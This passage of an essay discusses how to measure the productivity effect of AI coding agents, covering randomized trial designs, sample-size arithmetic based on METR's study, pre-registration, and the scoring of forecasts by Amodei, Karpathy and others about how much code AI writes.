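| Short, intensive trial at high pay | More people accept a few days without AI and finish their tasks | Money, and it misses effects that take months to appear |
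| Fixed tasks | Nobody can withhold the tasks that suit AI | The tasks may not resemble the developers' own work |
| Chance assigns whole developers or teams | Covers people who run several agents at once, and removes some of the selection of tasks | Needs far more people, and more of them may refuse |
| Company rollout in an order decided by lot | Busy or enthusiastic teams can't go first | The teams at the back of the queue have to wait, and teams affect each other |
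| Real removal of access for a month | Shows what people give up to keep agents | Disrupts work, and measures dependence as well as benefit |
| Blind grading months later | Catches hidden faults and code that is hard to change | Results arrive after newer models do |

The lottery would probably give the most evidence for the effort. A company that plans to buy an agent for all 40 of its teams could draw 20 at random to start in January and leave the others until July. For six months, the difference between the two groups would show the agent's effect, and the comparison wouldn't be skewed by fast-growing teams buying tools first. Many companies have already given agents to everybody, but they could still use a lottery for the newest model or a bigger token budget. That would measure the extra benefit of the upgrade, much as METR's pilot with two models did.

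Teams in the same company affect each other, though. If the first 20 teams send twice as many changes to reviewers they share with the rest, the other teams will wait longer for reviews. The agent will then look better than it is, because the comparison group has slowed down. Drawing lots between divisions that share no code or reviewers would be safer, but there would be fewer divisions to compare.

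Offering teams money to give up agents for a month could reveal the agents' value more reliably than a survey can. Suppose a company asks each team's manager for the smallest payment the team would accept, then draws a price at random for each team. If a manager asks for $20,000 and the draw is $30,000, the team gets $30,000 and works without agents. If the draw is $10,000, the team keeps them. Managers do best by naming their true figure, because with a higher one they could miss a payment they would have accepted, and with a lower one they could be paid too little. Among teams whose managers named similar figures, the draw randomly decides which ones lose their agents, so researchers can compare what those teams produce with and without them.

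But a team that has used agents for a year may no longer understand its own code well, so its first month without them would be unusually bad. The payment would reflect how much the team depends on agents, which could be more than it gained by adopting them.

Blind grading would be a good way to test claims about code quality. Researchers could mix changes made with and without agents, remove the names, and six months later ask developers who had seen none of the changes to find a fault or add a feature. Some developers would recognise an agent's style anyway, so researchers could check for this by asking them to guess which changes were made with an agent.

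### How many tasks would it take?

METR's first trial provides a way to estimate how large a better one should be. Its 95% interval ran from 2% to 39% more time. On the logarithmic scale that METR used, those limits are ln 1.02 = 0.02 and ln 1.39 = 0.33. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, a standard error being the typical size of the error due to chance, so here it was

(0.33 − 0.02) / 3.92 ≈ 0.08

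To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, a trial needs a standard error no bigger than the effect divided by 2.8. A 10% increase in time is ln 1.10 = 0.095 on this scale, so the standard error has to fall to 0.034. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of tasks, which gives

246 × (0.079 / 0.034)² ≈ 1,300 tasks

This is close to Lijo's estimate. The same calculation gives about 150 tasks for a 25% time saving and about 25 for a 50% saving. Small samples therefore don't explain the lack of good evidence on very large speed gains. If agents doubled the speed of most developers on most of their work, even a modest trial would show it, provided developers were willing to do half their tasks without them.

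These figures are correct only if every task provides independent information. But AI helps some developers more than others, and extra tasks from the same few people don't show how much it helps everyone else. Suppose the effect typically varies by about 20% from one developer to the next, or 0.2 on the logarithmic scale. With 16 developers, that variation alone produces a standard error of 0.2/√16 = 0.05, which is above the target of 0.034. Adding tasks from those 16 people wouldn't reduce this error, so the trial would need at least 35 developers.

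If chance assigns whole developers instead of tasks, the sample has to grow by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of tasks per developer and *ρ* is the share of the variation in task times that comes from differences between developers. With 20 tasks each and a *ρ* of 0.1, the factor is 2.9. The trial would then need almost 3,900 tasks from about 190 developers.

At two hours a task and $150 an hour, the pay would come to about $400,000 for 1,300 tasks and $1.2 million for 3,900. That is a lot for a nonprofit but very little for the industry. Companies have spent more than $34 billion on AI coding this year, according to *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026).

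### Agreeing on the test beforehand

A large trial could still leave both sides arguing over what it meant. Pre-registration helps because researchers publish their main measure and method of analysis before collecting data. If a tool has no effect, a study that tests it on five independent measures has a 23% chance of finding at least one statistically significant result by luck, and a study with 20 measures has a 64% chance. A researcher who chooses from 187 measures after collecting the data can find support for almost any conclusion.

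Forecasts can be pre-registered too. METR collected predictions before its first trial, so nobody who had predicted a time saving could claim afterwards to have expected a slowdown.

Adversarial collaboration goes further, because opponents design the test together and write down in advance which results would count against each of them. Supporters of two rival theories of consciousness did this in the Cogitate project, whose main results appeared in *Nature* in 2025. They agreed on what each theory predicted about the timing and location of brain activity, and other researchers then tested the predictions on 256 people. Some of the results contradicted each theory. Supporters of both theories went on defending them, but everyone could see which predictions had failed.

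An enthusiast like Grimm and a sceptic like Bennett could do something similar. For example, they could draw tasks at random from the backlogs of 50 companies, half of them with old, complicated code. Developers would use their own harness and the best model available on the starting date. The measured time would include all work until a change is merged, plus any repairs in the following six months. Grimm might predict that tasks will take less than 60% of the usual time, and Bennett more than 90%. They could agree that a result below 70% supports Grimm, one above 85% supports Bennett, and anything in between supports neither.

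Agreeing on the tasks and the harness beforehand would keep the sceptic from complaining later that the tasks were too easy and the enthusiast from blaming the harness. The enthusiast could still say that newer models would have done better, so the two should also agree to repeat a smaller version of the test with the best model available when the results come out.

### Did the forecasts come true?

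Forecasts with dates are an easier test, and a few are now old enough to score. The most famous came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 10 March 2025. He said he expected AI to be writing 90% of code in three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all" of it. He also said that programmers would still have to decide what to build and how to design it.

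The 90% forecast was wrong even for Anthropic, the company most favourable to it. About seven months after the forecast, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI was writing about half of the lines Anthropic merged, though a few teams had reached 90%. The company's share was probably closer to 90% if single-use scripts count, but few people would read the forecast that way. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that Google's share was similar, at 50%, in the autumn of 2025 and had risen to 75% by the following April.

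Redwood Research reads Amodei's forecast as giving about a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months. One way to score it is against a sceptic's forecast. Since 90% was not reached in that time, a sceptic who gave it a 20% chance assigned 80% to the actual outcome, compared with Amodei's 35%. That is 2.3 times as much, or about 1.2 bits, where one bit is a doubling of the probability given to the true outcome. The sceptic clearly wins, but a single result is weak evidence of who will be right next time.

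The twelve-month forecast can't be scored in this way, because "may" could mean a chance of 10% or 90%. Daring Fireball's blogger was one of the few doubters who had marked the date in a calendar. In *Claim Chowder* (2026), the blogger had expected the forecast to look laughable, but decided in March 2026 that AI might well be writing over 90% of all new lines. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) reports much lower figures from a survey of developers, who estimated on average that AI had written 27% of their code in the first quarter of 2026 and 52% in the second. DX sells tools for measuring developers' work. Because agents write so much code, their share of lines could be higher than developers think. Still, neither source shows that AI was writing "essentially all" of the industry's code.

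Other measures give very different results. Rojas reports that by September 2026, more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) examined 5,682 projects that much other software depends on, and found an explicit AI label on only 5% of commits in July. Both figures are minimums because neither includes AI use that leaves no trace. Forecasters who refer to "the code" therefore need to specify whose code they mean and how to count it.

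Amodei defended the forecast in an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, saying that it had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic. He also called it a very weak criterion and complained that people had taken it to mean that 90% of engineers would be unnecessary, which is a fair complaint given what he said about programmers in 2025. But the forecast's deadline was September 2025, so coming true after that doesn't make it right.

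Offhand figures from company staff need particular care. Fortune (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, saying in January that "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code was AI-generated. Five months later, the company's own report gave a much less definite figure of more than 80% for May.

Sceptics have had to revise their views too. In October 2025 Karpathy said that the industry was pretending agents were amazing when they weren't: "It's slop". Roytburg (2025), in *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?*, reports that Karpathy expected artificial general intelligence to take about ten years. By January 2026 he was programming mostly in English, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*, and thought that agents had crossed a "threshold of coherence" in December.

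Karpathy may still have been right about the agents of October 2025, since he was describing the tools he had then. Anyone who took his remarks to mean that useful coding agents were years away was proved wrong within about two months. The success of Codex and Claude Code doesn't refute his ten-year forecast, which runs to 2035 and concerns something more like a digital employee than a tool for writing code.

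Slogans are even harder to judge. Roytburg quotes Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, calling 2025 "the year of AI agents", while Karpathy preferred "decade of agents". Neither phrase can be proved false because neither is tied to a specific outcome.

Amodei made a more useful forecast in the interview with Patel when he said that AI would be able to do "end-to-end coding" in one or two years, which means by early 2028. He said this work includes setting up computers, testing features and writing memos. To score the forecast, somebody would still have to choose the employers, sample their tasks and set a pass mark, such as 90% of tasks accepted without changes. It would help if sceptics gave probabilities for the same question now.

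### Questions no trial can answer

Suppose a perfect study finds that agents let firms ship 20% more software with the same staff. One person might call this transformative because few tools have done so much for a whole industry in two years, while another might call it hype because the sellers promised ten times as much. A bigger sample wouldn't bring them any closer, because they agree about the result but judge it by different standards. They could at least report the 20% gain instead of arguing about what to call it.

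What counts as productivity also depends partly on values. Only three of the papers that Wittig and colleagues reviewed measured well-being, such as stress or fatigue. If an agent makes a task take 5% longer but leaves the developer less tired, the developer may want to keep it and the employer may not. A trial can measure both effects, but somebody still has to decide how much each matters. The same is true of a tool that helps experienced engineers but makes it harder for graduates to find a first job.

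The comparison with working without AI may also lose its meaning over time. An accountant could do a month's work today without a spreadsheet, but this would be a poor test of what spreadsheets have added, because offices have reorganised around them and few people still have the old skills. If the same happens with coding agents, researchers will still be able to compare one agent with another, but they will find it much harder to learn how developers would have worked if agents had never arrived. Trials that need people to work without agents would then be harder to run in five years than they are now.
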